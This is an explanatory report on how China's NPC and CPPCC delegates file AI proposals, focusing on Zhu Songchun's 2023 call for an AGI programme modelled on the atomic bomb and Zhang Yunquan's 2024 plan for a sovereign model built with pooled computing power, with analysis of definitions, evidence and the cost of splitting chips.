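# Proposals on AGI and AI safety at China's Two Sessions, 2023–2026

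## How delegates submit proposals and how the government answers them

Each March, China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and its main political advisory body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), hold their annual meetings in Beijing. These concurrent meetings are known as the Two Sessions. About five thousand delegates attend, called deputies in the NPC and members in the CPPCC. They include officials, army officers, farmers and film directors, as well as some of the country's best-known computer scientists and technology executives.

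Any delegate may submit policy proposals. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some delegates have asked for a state programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and others for tests, rules or money to make AI safe or secure. These proposals are requests to the government, usually from one person, rather than government plans, and they almost never lead to a vote. A proposal's influence depends on who may file it, who has to read it and what answer the law requires.

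### The two bodies and who sits in them

On paper, the NPC is the highest organ of state power. It can amend the constitution, fill the top state offices, pass the most important laws and approve the budget. It meets for about ten days a year, and a Standing Committee of around 170 people passes most laws in between. NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a guide from a website that follows the legislature, accepts "rubber stamp" as a fair description of the full congress, which has never voted down an item on its agenda. The Standing Committee has been slightly less compliant. It once failed to pass a bill, on highways, and has shelved four others indefinitely.

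The CPPCC has no legislative power. The CPPCC National Committee's *Introduction to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024) describes it as an organisation of the "united front", the Communist Party's name for its work to win and keep the support of people outside the Party. Members discuss policy, comment on how officials carry it out and submit advice, which the Party and the government do not have to follow.

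The two bodies choose their members, including scientists and company heads, in different ways. NPC deputies are elected for five-year terms by lower congresses, mainly provincial ones, rather than by ordinary voters. The CPPCC fills its seats from 34 sectors, including science and technology, economics, and the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official association of private business. Candidates are identified through consultation within each sector, and the CPPCC's standing committee makes the final choice. At least 60 percent of the members of each new CPPCC must come from outside the Communist Party, though all members must accept the Party's leadership. Members must also be influential in their field, so a seat is partly a mark of status for the founder of a large company.

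Neither seat is a full-time job, and under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Deputies* (2025), deputies continue their own work and employers must pay them for days spent on congress business. Pekingnology's *"Suggestions" and "Proposals" from Two Sessions* (2021), a personal newsletter by a journalist at the state news agency Xinhua, argues that delegates come to Beijing because of their full-time jobs. On this view, a chip designer would be expected to ask for help for chip designers. The newsletter's own example is the chairman of a pig-farming group, who told the press about his request for special financing for large livestock companies. The deputies law forbids deputies to meddle in bidding or to engage in disguised commercial activity for personal gain, but it does not plainly forbid them to ask for a policy that would help their whole industry,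 including their own firm.

The seats still have some value despite these limits. NPC Observer's *March 2025* (2025) cites research showing that deputies do press their constituents' interests, "within strictly policed bounds", and bring policymakers information on nonsensitive matters. The industrial side of AI policy appears to be one of these matters.

### Motions, suggestions and CPPCC proposals

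English-language reports often use "proposal" for three different documents. For example, the 226 "proposals" in Xinhua's *Lawmakers submit 226 proposals to annual legislative session* (2026) were all motions from the March 2026 session, and the article reports more than 7,000 suggestions separately.

| | Motion (*yi'an*) | Suggestion (*jianyi*) | CPPCC proposal (*ti'an*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | 30 or more NPC deputies, or a whole delegation | One NPC deputy | One CPPCC member or several; also a member party or organisation, a special committee, or a discussion group at the session |
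| What it asks for | Action by the legislature itself, usually a law | Action by almost any official body | Action by almost any official body |
| When | At the annual session, before a deadline | At any time | At any time |
| Who sorts it | The session's secretariat | The Deputies Affairs Commission of the NPC Standing Committee | The CPPCC's proposals committee |
| Who answers | A special committee of the NPC | Usually a ministry | Usually a ministry |
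| Answer due | Committee report by the end of the year | Three months after referral, six if the matter is complex | No deadline in the deputies law |

The motion formally carries the most weight of these. Under the rules of procedure of the National People's Congress (2021), a delegation (the deputies of one province, for instance) or any thirty deputies may submit one. The presidium, which runs the session, decides whether to put it on the agenda, and almost never does. *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (NPC Observer, 2024) reports that only one motion in the previous 45 years went before the session that received it, a 1993 request concerning preparations for the handover of Hong Kong. Organisers largely fix the agenda before deputies arrive, and only about half of motions contain a draft law to vote on.

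The presidium therefore passes motions to the NPC's special committees. The committees ask the relevant ministries for their views, talk to the sponsors, and report to the Standing Committee in October or December. A 2023 motion for an AI law went through this process. Motions can still lead to legislation. A 2021 motion on protecting black soil, the fertile farmland of the north-east, led a committee to draft a law that year.

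A suggestion needs one signature and can go to almost any official body. The Deputies Affairs Commission, which the Standing Committee set up in June 2023, sorts suggestions and refers each to the body responsible. Article 51 of the deputies law then requires that body to consult the deputy and to respond within three months of the referral, or within six if the suggestion is many-sided or hard to handle. The article does not require the body to agree with the suggestion.

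CPPCC proposals work in much the same way but have a weaker legal basis. According to China Daily's *议案与提案 motion&proposal* (2010), a motion becomes binding once the NPC adopts it, while a CPPCC proposal is not binding even if adopted. The CPPCC screens proposals before registering them. *Serving the people*, a release from the state broadcaster CGTN, reports that 5,621 proposals were filed over a year and 4,791 were registered, so about one in seven was not registered in its own right. Under the CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), which builds on the national rules, the committee passes a registered proposal to a handling body, which must reply in writing. As for time limits, the deputies law does not cover CPPCC members, and the CPPCC's own introduction mentions none. A 2012 directive from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet,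 urged departments to reply promptly.

In practice, the same government bodies handle most suggestions and CPPCC proposals. State Council departments dealt with about 96 percent of each in 2023, according to People's Daily (2024).

### One suggestion from filing to reply

Suppose Chen Lan, an invented computer science professor in Wuhan, is an NPC deputy. She wants the state to build a public laboratory to test large models before companies release them. "Large models" is the usual Chinese term for large language models and similar systems.

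Over the winter she visits developers and reads the briefing material that the Deputies Affairs Commission sends to deputies. She then writes a few pages setting out the problem and her request. She needs no co-signers because she is asking ministries to spend money rather than asking the NPC to pass a law. She files the text on an online platform. China Daily's *Deputy suggestion process to be standardized* (2025) reports that the platform went into service in 2024 and lets deputies track what happens to their suggestions. A few days before the session opens, a Wuhan newspaper interviews her and runs the story under the headline "Deputy calls for national AI testing laboratory", before any ministry has taken up her request.

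The commission's staff must now decide which organisation should handle the suggestion. The laboratory concerns the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, so the three confer on the choice. Kong (2026), a deputy director of the commission, describes this stage in *How are deputies' suggestions handled?*. At the 2025 assignment meeting, on March 26, the commission distributed that year's suggestions among 211 organisations. If Chen's had been one of them and had gone to the industry ministry, for example, the ministry would have had to reply to her by June 26, or by September 26 if it judged the matter complex.

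An official telephones Chen to ask what she has in mind, and may visit her. Kong praises face-to-face discussions and joint field research, though that is the commission's account of its own work. The ministry then replies by letter, listing what it already does about testing and promising to study her idea. Under the rules in force in early 2021, which Pekingnology quotes, a dissatisfied deputy could object and have the matter handled again. If the leaders of the Standing Committee named Chen's suggestion a key suggestion, an NPC special committee would supervise its handling.

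If Chen had wanted to propose a law on testing, she would have needed 29 other deputies to join her and waited until the end of the year for a committee's report. If she had been a CPPCC member, she could have submitted the same proposal there, and quite possibly the same official would have drafted the answer.

### Why the texts are hard to find

A reader probably couldn't check the Wuhan newspaper against what Chen filed, because the NPC doesn't publish the full texts of motions. NPC Observer's *May 2025* (2025) reports that the Standing Committee issued a list of the 2025 motions in early April, with their titles, lead sponsors and number of sponsors. The special committees summarize the contents only at the end of the year, seldom in more than a few sentences per motion.

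Pekingnology identified no central place where suggestions and CPPCC proposals are published. Ministries post many of their replies, but a reply does not reproduce the whole request and sometimes omits the name of the delegate who made it. The deputies law requires the authorities to publish reports on how they handled suggestions, which is different from publishing the suggestions.

When the text of a proposal is not public, delegates and their employers are the main source of information about it. In the days before the session, companies issue press releases on what their chairman will propose, and the chairman gives interviews. Yu's *Two Sessions on AI*, a survey of the March 2024 meetings for the newsletter ChinaTalk, relied on such coverage because the proposals' texts were not public.

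This material is limited evidence of what a proposal contains. An interview preserves the delegate's own words, but one given in late February describes what the delegate intends to file. A press release is also written for customers, investors and local officials, and a company can leave out whatever is dull or awkward. Newspapers reduce a document of several pages to a paragraph, and translators shorten it further. If a summary of a proposal does not mention the risk of losing control of AI, the delegate may never have raised it, or a reporter may have cut it.

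### What AGI and *anquan* can mean

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is hard to translate because *tongyong* is an everyday word for "general-purpose". Some Chinese writers use the term as most Western researchers use AGI, for a machine that could match people at almost any intellectual task. Others mean only a model that does many things. China Daily's *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (2024) uses the weaker sense, describing AGI as the ability of one system to handle many different jobs, such as drafting an essay, finding faults in code or preparing a business plan, in contrast to earlier programs that were good at one thing.

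By that definition, ChatGPT was AGI on the day of its release. A national plan for AGI is then a plan to catch up with American large models, and a delegate can support it without a view on whether machines will equal human beings. The term alone does not show which sense a delegate intends, but the delegate's requests for state funding are often a better guide.

*Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". In AI policy, safety usually means keeping a system from doing harm through its own faults or by slipping out of human control, while security means protecting networks, data and the state against attackers, leaks and, in China, forbidden content. The March 2024 issue of AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, uses both translations. It uses "safety" for Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement at a Two Sessions press conference that AI must be *anquan*, by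 which he meant that AI should be predictable, under human control and open to human interpretation. It uses "security" for the title of a standards committee's requirements for generative AI services, issued a week earlier, which cover such things as discriminatory output and breaches of "core socialist values". According to the newsletter, several delegates' proposals that year treated AI *anquan* as information security or cybersecurity. A proposal described in a headline as being about "AI safety" may therefore have nothing to do with loss of control.

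### Six delegates

Six people stand out among the delegates who have filed proposals on AI since 2023:

- Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher, directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and is a CPPCC member.
- Zhang Yunquan, a supercomputing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, is a CPPCC member.
- Liu Qingfeng, founder and chairman of iFlytek, a partly state-owned company best known for speech recognition, is an NPC deputy.
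- Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet-security company Qihoo 360, is a CPPCC member.
- Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, is a CPPCC member.
- Lei Jun, founder and chief executive of Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, is an NPC deputy.

Only Liu and Lei can sign a motion or hold a ministry to the three-month deadline in the deputies law. Zhu, Zhang, Zhou and Qi can also ask for a law or a national programme, but as members of an advisory body they are formally giving advice.

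## Zhu Songchun, 2023: AGI as a programme on the scale of the atomic bomb

The CPPCC's annual meeting opened in Beijing in March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. As it opened, Zhu Songchun asked the government to give AGI the same status as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state-run programme of the 1950s to 1970s that produced China's nuclear weapons, its missiles and its first satellite.

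The full text of the proposal is not public. The evidence for its contents is a Chinese press summary that mixes quotations from Zhu with a reporter's paraphrase. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* includes a translation of the summary.

### What Zhu asked for

Zhu argued that AGI would be the "strategic high ground" of international competition in science and technology for the next ten to twenty years, and as influential as an "atomic bomb" in information technology. The ten to twenty years referred to the competition, not to when AGI would arrive. He expected AGI to disrupt military affairs, industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation" (roughly, the contest to shape what people believe). If China built a truly general intelligence first, in his view, it would hold the "ace in the hole". He noted that many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable only six months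 earlier.

According to the summary, Microsoft had put more than $3 billion into OpenAI by 2022 and planned to add $10 billion over the next few years, while the United States had spent more than $2 billion on AGI research in university laboratories. The $2 billion figure is attributed to an unnamed "credible public document". None of the three figures appears in a direct quotation, so the reporter may have added them. Even if accurate, they support only part of Zhu's case. They show that this research had become expensive, but not that a government had to run it, since Microsoft's money was one company's investment in another. That month, Zhou Hongyi called for a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI", with large technology companies and research institutes working together.

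Zhu feared that the gap with the United States would widen. He proposed that the central government plan AGI clusters under domestic control, with groups of research organisations, companies and investment funds that together would cover the whole chain. The press summary gives no budget, lead agency or deadline and does not mention safety, though the reporter may have cut something. One reader of ChinaTalk's roundup complained that the delegates' plans left safety out. This was fair to Zhu's proposal as reported, but a little unfair to Kou Gang, another CPPCC member, who had asked for ethical norms and legal red lines.

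### What he means by AGI

Zhu's definition of AGI demands much more than a model that can do many jobs. He gives his conditions in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an interview for the state-run financial outlet Economic View. The system must be able to complete an unlimited range of tasks, not just those on a predefined list. It must notice what needs doing without being told, like a dinner guest who sees dirty plates and starts washing up. It must also make decisions based on its own values rather than passively from data.

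The translator of Yuan's article rendered the Chinese term as "general purpose AI", its weaker sense, which does not fit Zhu's meaning well. ChatGPT could already do many tasks in 2023, but it acted only when prompted, and that alone disqualifies it as AGI under Zhu's definition.

He has since made human values an explicit part of the definition. In a July 2026 interview for Tencent Tech, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (Xiaojing, 2026), he said that an AGI's behaviour must align with human values and social norms. He describes any agent by three components: C, the cognitive architecture that organises information and decisions; U, its abilities, such as perception, language and movement; and V, the value system that drives its choice of goals.

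In this scheme, "value" makes an agent act without instructions and is also supposed to keep its conduct acceptable to people. It can do the first without the second, since an agent may have strong values that conflict with human ones. Including alignment in the definition of AGI does not explain how to achieve it.

### BIGAI and its artificial child

Zhu took his doctorate at Harvard and worked at Brown, Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles, according to a brochure from his institute. He returned to China in September 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which he was already running when he asked the state for an AGI programme in 2023. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the city's Party committee and government guided the institute's creation and that the ministries of science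 and education backed it.

BIGAI's best-known product is Tong Tong, an AI agent in the form of a little girl, which it unveiled in 2024. The institute designed Tong Tong to understand its surroundings, set itself tasks and plan how to carry them out. In March 2024, Zhu said it had the "complete neural and value system" of a child of three or four, according to Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024). By 2026, the team said some of Tong Tong's abilities were at the level of a child of five or six.

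BIGAI, which developed Tong Tong, measures such progress with its own Tong Test, which is inspired by developmental tests for infants and scores both abilities and values. Xiao (2026), in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”*, reports that Tong Tong came first overall in an authoritative evaluation and beat GPT-5 and other leading foreign models on six subtasks. The report doesn't name the evaluation, and GPT-5 was nearly a year old by then. A stronger test of the design would be whether people outside BIGAI find Tong Tong useful. Xiaojing writes that its commercial value was still unproven as of July 2026.

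### Why he doubts language models

Zhu has argued since the winter of 2022–23 that large language models will not become AGI. One of his reasons is that they learn statistical associations between words, and fluent text does not prove that they understand physical objects, causes or people's intentions. In a 2025 book he called them brains in a vat, able to talk but with nothing to connect their words to the world.

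He also thinks that making models larger cannot fix this. Just as no amount of training can take an animal beyond the limits of its brain, he argues, more data and chips will not give a language model goals or an understanding of causes if its design does not allow for them. He compares scaling to giving a pupil stacks of exam papers and hoping that general ability will follow. His alternative is "small data, big tasks", meaning that an agent should learn from few examples while pursuing demanding goals.

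Zhu's argument from brains may show that every design has limits, but it does not show that the limits of today's large models fall short of general intelligence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expect further gains from better architectures, stronger reasoning and combining text with other kinds of data. Some of those changes would address his objections without requiring developers to abandon large models.

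Zhu's own evidence also weakens his argument. In the published text of his July 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he recalled that the US government had asked Anthropic the month before to suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, and he took this as proof that frontier AI had become a strategic resource. It is hard to see why a government would guard the models so closely if their importance were mostly salesmanship. Xiaojing suggests that a fall in technology shares that summer partly supported Zhu's view. But share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and Zhu himself insists that commercial value and progress towards AGI are separate.

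Zhu has a stake in whether large models lead to AGI. If they do, public money should go to the teams with the most chips, and if they do not, the case for an institute like BIGAI is much stronger. This does not make him wrong, and he had a similar research programme before ChatGPT. But his 2023 proposal is odd, because he used ChatGPT's success to argue that AGI was urgent while denying that ChatGPT was the way to get there.

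### How far the weapons analogy holds

The comparison is partly sound. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China in 1960, and the weapons programme had to continue without them. In 2023, Chinese AI developers faced American controls on the export of advanced chips. Returning scientists mattered in both cases. Qian Xuesen, China's best-known rocket scientist, came home from California in 1955, and Zhu did the same in 2020. Large AI models also need equipment that few laboratories can afford alone, as Bai Chunli, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in a May 2023 speech covered in Huanqiu's *中科院原院长白春礼:2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元* (2023). He called for a "new whole-nation system", an updated form of the state mobilisation behind the bomb, to break through in core technologies.

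The analogy is weaker on the goal, because it was obvious whether a bomb had gone off, while there is no agreed test for AGI. A system that satisfied OpenAI might fail every one of Zhu's conditions. Chinese physicists also knew from the American and Soviet tests that a bomb was possible and roughly why it worked, whereas Zhu thinks ChatGPT, the great demonstration of 2022, points in the wrong direction. When experts disagree this much, a state takes a large risk by concentrating its resources on one design. It could fund several, as the Manhattan Project did by developing uranium and plutonium bombs side by side, and Zhu himself said in 2025 that there was no single path to AGI. But it would then lose some of the concentration that makes the weapons model attractive.

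China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the United States. It was the fifth country to do so, but the bomb still deterred attack. Zhu's "ace in the hole" depends on China reaching AGI first, and Two Bombs, One Satellite offers little support for that because it succeeded in catching up with other countries.

The state was also the weapons programme's only customer, and secrecy suited it. AI developers sell to millions of users and learn many of their skills in companies and open-source projects. Zhang Zhihua (2023), a Peking University professor, worried in April 2023 that the cost of computing would shut such people out. He wanted the state to build a shared platform for computing power and data, which is closer to public infrastructure than to a weapons programme. When Xi Jinping called for nationwide mobilisation behind AI two years later, he also told officials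 to put practical application first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). Johnson describes a similar division of labour, in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products.

The comparison also leaves out danger. Zhu likened AGI to the bomb in its influence, and the press summary does not mention accidents, arms control or misuse. By Zhu's definition, AGI would look for its own tasks, unlike a bomb, so its makers would face a problem of control that the weapons designers never had.

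The analogy outlived the proposal all the same: Zhang Yunquan used it in 2024 to argue for a national model.

### From weapon to household helper, 2024–2026

By the next session Zhu had changed his examples. Speaking to reporters on 10 March 2024, he called AGI a typical case of "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from advanced technology. CGTN reports that he spoke of AI agents that would look after the elderly, do housework and keep people company. He still described AGI as a race of great importance to the nation, but now said that talent was the key to winning it. The year before, eight more universities had joined BIGAI, Peking University and Tsinghua in a joint training scheme. He ended with the hope that China would find a path on which "AGI can be developed safely and benefit mankind", but attached no rule or test to it.

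At a Peking University forum in January 2025, Zhu spoke about who controls the story of AI. He told Yuan that Americans had spread the belief that other countries could not overcome their lack of data, computing power and chips, and that this belief drained confidence elsewhere and drew capital to the United States. In the 2023 summary, American spending was a reason for China to spend, but he now treated the fascination with it as part of the problem. Yuan's article mentions safety in only one sentence, which says the Tong Test offers "proactive solutions" to problems of AI safety and governance. Examining an agent's values could help with safety, but the article does not explain how the test would detect bad values.

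It is unclear whether Zhu filed proposals on AGI in 2025 or 2026. His published views from those years are in a book, speeches and interviews. In the Shanghai speech of July 2026 he listed talk of an AI threat among the ideas that had misled the industry, and accused its promoters of "Oppenheimer-style marketing" to attract capital. He also criticised what he called America's "AI Manhattan Project", which he saw as an attempt to make AGI a weapon in competition with China. Zhu had himself compared AGI to the atomic bomb in 2023. He did so to convey AGI's importance, whereas the people he criticised in 2026 used the bomb to convey danger, but both used the comparison to raise money.

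In October 2026 he discussed the AI+ initiative, the government's programme to apply AI across the economy, in People's Daily Online's *AI+，塑造智能经济新形态* (2026). There he called AI a strategic technology spreading through the economy and society with unprecedented speed.

Over these years, value alignment became a fixed part of Zhu's description of AGI, but he presents it as something a well-designed agent will have. He does not treat its absence as a danger the state should guard against, and he dismisses much of the talk of such dangers as salesmanship.

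### What was already under way

Parts of the state had taken an interest in general AI well before the 2023 session. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics. Johnson quotes the phrase, but writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term for AGI. BIGAI was founded in 2020. Zhu led experimental AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities from 2021, according to Peking University's *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*.

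The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a state funder of basic research, had a programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI. Its call for 2023, NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023), is dated 31 March, less than four weeks after Zhu's proposal made the news, so officials are very unlikely to have drafted its eighteen research directions in response to him. The foundation complained, much as Zhu does, that deep learning was fragile, hard to explain and too dependent on data, and it invited work that combined learning with rules or drew on brain science. The funding was modest, with 25 to 30 of the smaller grants planned at about 800,000 yuan each over three years, or roughly three million dollars in all.

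Beijing's city government responded to ChatGPT before Zhu did at the CPPCC. In a mid-February white paper, it promised to help leading companies build a rival, according to TechNode's *Beijing city government announces plan to support AI development* (2023).

### The Politburo's sentence

In late April 2023, less than two months after the session, the Politburo, a body of 24 senior Party leaders, mentioned AGI in the official account of a meeting. According to Heide's translation in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the leaders wanted officials to attach importance to developing general AI, to create an environment for innovation and to attach importance to preventing risks. Jiang and Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that this was the first mention of AGI in a Politburo statement. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*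 adds that it was apparently the term's first use in a statement attributed to Xi, though other officials had used it before.

The sentence came from a quarterly meeting on the economy, where it followed a passage on electric vehicles and charging stations. The leaders seem to have viewed general AI as an industry to nurture rather than a secret weapon, and they did not mention Two Bombs, One Satellite or a national programme. It is less certain what they meant by general AI. The official newspaper Economic Daily explained it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is closer to Zhu's idea than to a chatbot because it includes autonomy.

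The Politburo did not define "risks" either. A Party meeting that Xi chaired on 30 May gives some indication of what it meant. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) reports that the meeting stressed political security and better "security governance" of internet data and AI. Heide translates what appears to be the same phrase from Xi as AI "safety governance", since *anquan* can mean either. "Security" is the likelier reading, because the sentence also covers internet data and the meeting was about political security. Even so, the Politburo had paired AGI with some form of caution, which Zhu's proposal, as the press reported it, had not.

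### City measures and a ministry competition

On the day of that Party meeting, Beijing's city government announced measures to promote AGI, as China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reports. The English summary from the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) lists 21 of them. Item 11 supports Zhu's approach and reads almost like a description of BIGAI. It promises work on basic theory for AGI and on new routes through general agents, robots and brain-inspired systems. Most of the other measures support large models, the route Zhu distrusts, by providing shared computing power, Chinese training text and software for AI chips. Because BIGAI was a local institute that the city had helped to found, it didn't need a CPPCC proposal to get its approach included.

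Beijing's city government paid more attention to safety than Zhu had. Heide found that it wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop ways of evaluating models, and wanted security assessments for models that could sway public opinion on a large scale. It also encouraged work on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what people mean. The official English summary mentions evaluation platforms and security assessments but omits the phrase "intent alignment".

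A companion plan set a target of 300 billion yuan, about $42 billion, for the city's core AI industry by 2025. Shanghai and Shenzhen issued AI policies at about the same time (Jin, 2023, *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*). Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen, followed with AGI measures in November. Anhui adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in December it co-hosted a competition that drew more than 300 teams and offered some winners provincial subsidies. Inner Mongolia held a contest for more than 120 companies the same month. Both contests were about applications.

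In 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ran a competition for "future industries", in which teams applied to solve problems from a published list. AGI was one of four tracks, alongside humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and the metaverse. China Electronics News (2024) reports 52 problems across the four tracks. The competition gave AGI national support, but at a far lower rank than the atomic bomb. The newspaper's article, by analysts at the think tank CCID, names ChatGPT as the leading example of "general AI" large models, the kind of system that Zhu says will never reach AGI.

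## Zhang Yunquan, 2024: a national model built with pooled computing power

By March 2024, regulators had approved more than 40 Chinese large models for public release, about a fifth of those in existence, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's lawmakers call for more AI development to catch up with US* (2024). Zhang Yunquan, a supercomputing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, objected that so many models were using up chips the country needed for a better one. He asked the state to coordinate the country's resources, form teams of experts and companies, and build a "sovereign-level" foundation model. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many tasks.

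The proposal is not public. The fullest account is Global Times' *Political advisor proposes establishing national team to address China's supercomputing bottleneck* (2024), which combines passages from Zhang's text with a 5 March interview. Yu translates another quotation. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, traces that quotation to a 7 March article on the web portal Sohu.

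### The case against a hundred models

Zhang's argument starts with hardware. American export controls kept Nvidia's best training chips out of China, and Chinese companies struggled to replace them. Limits on semiconductor production and the US entity list, a trade blacklist, held them back. They also had a software problem, because so much AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A Chinese chip maker could write its own software from scratch or make its chips compatible with CUDA, but in Zhang's view compatibility left it open to restrictions and legal risks.

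He then criticised how Chinese companies used the chips they had. Some built on foreign open-source models and largely repeated one another's work. The "battle among hundreds of models", as Chinese commentators called it, had spread computing power so thinly that it delayed a sovereign-level model.

To remedy this, he proposed a national team of leading experts and the major AI chip makers, modeled on the Two Bombs, One Satellite program. The team would develop chips, software and systems to compete with Nvidia's, drawing on China's experience with supercomputers, Zhang's own field. It would also set national standards and determine the best technical route for training chips. Agreeing on a route could be awkward because each chip maker would have its own product to defend, and Zhang did not tell Global Times how they would do it.

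### A term borrowed from Nvidia

Zhang took his definition of sovereign AI from Nvidia, the American company whose chips he wanted to replace. Lee's post on Nvidia's blog, *What Is Sovereign AI?*, defines it as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) dates the post to 28 February 2024, six days before Zhang's interview. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said in late 2023 that every country needed sovereign AI, according to CNAS's *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024).

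Nvidia had a commercial reason to promote the idea. In May 2024 it described sovereign AI as one of its multibillion-dollar lines of business, DFRLab reports. Lee's examples include a supercomputer with 1,016 Nvidia chips that the French company Scaleway was building, and one that the Italian company Fastweb planned to build with Nvidia technology to train an Italian-language model. In Nvidia's view, a country can have sovereign AI if it owns a data centre with American chips. Zhang wanted the chips to be Chinese as well, because the US government could cut off the supply of American ones.

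Sovereign AI and AGI are separate goals. AGI, in either of its Chinese senses, refers to what a system can do, while sovereignty refers to who can build it and with whose equipment. A mediocre chatbot trained in China on Chinese chips would be sovereign, but a human-level system trained on rented American servers would not.

Zhang argued that sovereign AI affected a country's military, political and economic competitiveness, and that China risked being "sanctioned and suppressed" if it fell behind. The United States had already restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. In the press accounts, Zhang describes the danger as foreign pressure and does not discuss accidents or loss of control.

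### What splitting the chips costs

An example with invented numbers shows why Zhang's complaint matters. Suppose a country has 100,000 identical chips and cannot get more. Each chip can perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but developers get only 40 percent of that speed in a large training run because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. A run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total number of operations in the run is the number of chips × the speed of each × the share of that speed in use × the number of seconds.

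| How the country arranges its chips | Chips in the largest run | Share of speed in use | Operations in the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 developers with equal shares | 1,000 | 40% | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| One company with a fifth of the chips, 80 small ones with the rest | 20,000 | 40% | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| One team with all the chips on one site | 100,000 | 40% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| One team with all the chips, scattered across the country | 100,000 | 10% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |

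The hundred equal developers together perform as many operations as the single team on one site, but the largest run any of them can do is a hundred times smaller. One developer would need more than 27 years to perform as many operations as the team does in 100 days.

But chips are rarely divided so evenly, and the size of the largest run depends on the biggest developer's share rather than the number of developers. In the second case, closing all 80 small companies and giving their chips to the leader would make its largest run five times bigger, not a hundred times.

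Distance also limits pooled computing power, because chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly and sit idle when the links between cities are slow. If spreading out the chips cuts the useful share to 10 percent, the entire national stock barely outperforms the company with 20,000 chips in one place. Zhang appears to have had a similar problem in mind when he dismissed "East Data, West Computing", the state project to move data processing to China's cheaper western regions. According to the South China Morning Post, he thought the project would not help train large models because it mainly served traditional data centres and cloud computing.

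The arithmetic also treats every operation as equally productive. If a developer finds a training method that needs a tenth of the operations, 1,000 chips can do the work of 10,000. A hundred developers have more chances to find such a method than one team does.

### What the competing companies built

The best evidence for competition came from DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou. In January 2025, ten months after Zhang's proposal, it released R1, an open model that drew worldwide attention for its performance and low cost.

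At the next session, Zhang told Ma, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势*, that DeepSeek had reached a world-class level with little computing power, through better algorithms and more efficient parallel processing. He also thought its success exposed China's lack of high-end computing centres. This is a fair point, because a company that does well with few chips might do better with many. But DeepSeek was one of the many developers whose competition he had called wasteful.

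Zhang compared a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at Elon Musk's company xAI, rated at 200 EFLOPS (an EFLOPS is a quintillion operations per second), with China's largest publicly reported AI computing centre, which had about 10,000 chips and 6.6 EFLOPS. He called this a gap of two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold, but by his own figures it was about thirtyfold. Adjusting for his estimates of training efficiency (70 to 80 percent abroad and at most 30 percent in China) widens the gap to roughly seventy-fivefold. Chinese companies may also have had larger clusters that they did not disclose.

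Zhang's 2025 proposal gave companies a bigger role. He wanted the state to concentrate resources on the leading large-model developers, which would build a world-leading, open-source sovereign model. He still asked for a large national cluster and for smaller centres to join a common pool. The state would approve new AI computing centres only if they passed a test of their ability to train or run large models.

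By then the biggest companies were concentrating computing power with their own money. Alibaba planned to spend more than 380 billion yuan (over $50 billion) on cloud and AI hardware in three years, and ByteDance 90 billion yuan on AI chips in 2025 alone, according to Huanqiu's *两会聚焦* (2025). Zhang's case is strongest when the supply of computing power is fixed, but the national supply was growing. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year.

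In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another private company, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the values set during training). *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) calls it the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters. Size does not prove quality, but there is also evidence of demand for Chinese models. By early August they had led in use for fifteen weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers, mainly overseas, access to many companies' models. Low prices may account for some of that lead.

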